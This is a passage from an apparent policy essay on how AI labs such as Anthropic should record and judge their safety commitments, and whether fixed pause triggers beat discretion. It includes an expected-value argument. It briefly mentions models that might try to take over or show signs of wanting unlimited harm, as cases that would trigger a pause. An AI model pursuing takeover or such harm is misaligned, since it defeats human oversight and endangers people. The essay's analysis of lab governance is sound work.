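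Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested something similar for companies' early safety commitments. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases unfinished and then improves, and thought critics might do better to look at how often firms revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Anthropic has revised its scaling policy several times, and some revisions loosened it, so a review should also record whether each change tightened or loosened the policy and whether the lab made it after the old rule became inconvenient.

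Finally, a lab should keep a record of the options it has used and those it has let lapse. Anthropic's oldest entry would be its decision in the summer of 2022 not to release the first Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* (2024), that decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, and the race Amodei hoped to avoid began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. The decision also won him credibility with people who worried about AI. He told the magazine that he suspected it was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut". The record should include that doubt, since the decision seems to have earned trust but delayed the race very little.

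Lapses would be harder for a lab to write down. One candidate is Anthropic's failure to keep its promise to define its fourth safety level fully before it reached the third. Some apparent lapses would be good judgement. Carlsmith thinks a lab should use its "crying danger" points wisely, because officials may stop listening to a company that raises the alarm too often. A lab could defend its silence on those grounds if it had written down at the time what evidence would make it speak.

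### What a fixed rule throws away

Defenders of the frontier strategy object that fixed triggers remove the flexibility that makes an option valuable. A lab that has promised to stop at a certain test score must stop even if its safeguards turn out to be excellent, and may carry on in a dangerous situation that the test wasn't designed to detect.

Karnofsky put the objection well in the 2025 interview, in an answer quoted by a reader of Carlsmith's post. Speaking for himself and not trying to match Anthropic's policy, he said no capability threshold would decide whether he paused. He thought a very capable model might be safe to keep if there were strong evidence that it wasn't trying to take over. In doubtful cases, he would ask his policy team and people who knew other companies whether an announcement would build support for regulation or just be laughed at. He called this an "inherently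 difficult political judgement" and didn't think he could draw a line in advance.

Suppose a worrying event occurs, and acting on it has a 30 percent chance of cutting the risk by 10 points and a 70 percent chance of raising it by 2, because a less careful rival moves ahead. A lab that always acts expects to cut risk by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points. A lab that can tell the cases apart and acts only when it helps expects to cut risk by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. Always acting therefore loses almost half of the value that a flexible lab could get.

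But the lab with discretion earns 3 points only if it always acts when action helps. If commercial pressure stops it in half of those cases, its expected score is 1.5 points, slightly less than that of the lab with the rule. Discretion is better only if the lab would act in more than about 53 percent of the helpful cases. People who disagree about fixed triggers therefore largely disagree about the lab's willingness to act, and a supporter who puts that willingness at 0.5 has no strong reason to prefer discretion.

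However, a rule's value depends on the lab's willingness to keep it. A lab that followed its rule only half the time would expect 0.8 points, and Anthropic has already loosened its promise to pause. The strictest conditions should therefore cover the cases where flexibility is worth least. Karnofsky described one such case, saying he would want no further part in a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. A lab could define those signs in advance and ask its embedded evaluators to look for them.

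For doubtful cases, a lab could commit to explaining its decision publicly instead of committing to stop. Within 30 days of a named event, it would say whether it was acting, why, and what its evaluators thought. It could also ask governments and rivals beforehand what they would do if it paused, and record their answers. This would preserve most of the judgement that Karnofsky wants to keep. If the lab declined to act on three such occasions, outsiders could compare its three dated explanations with what happened next.
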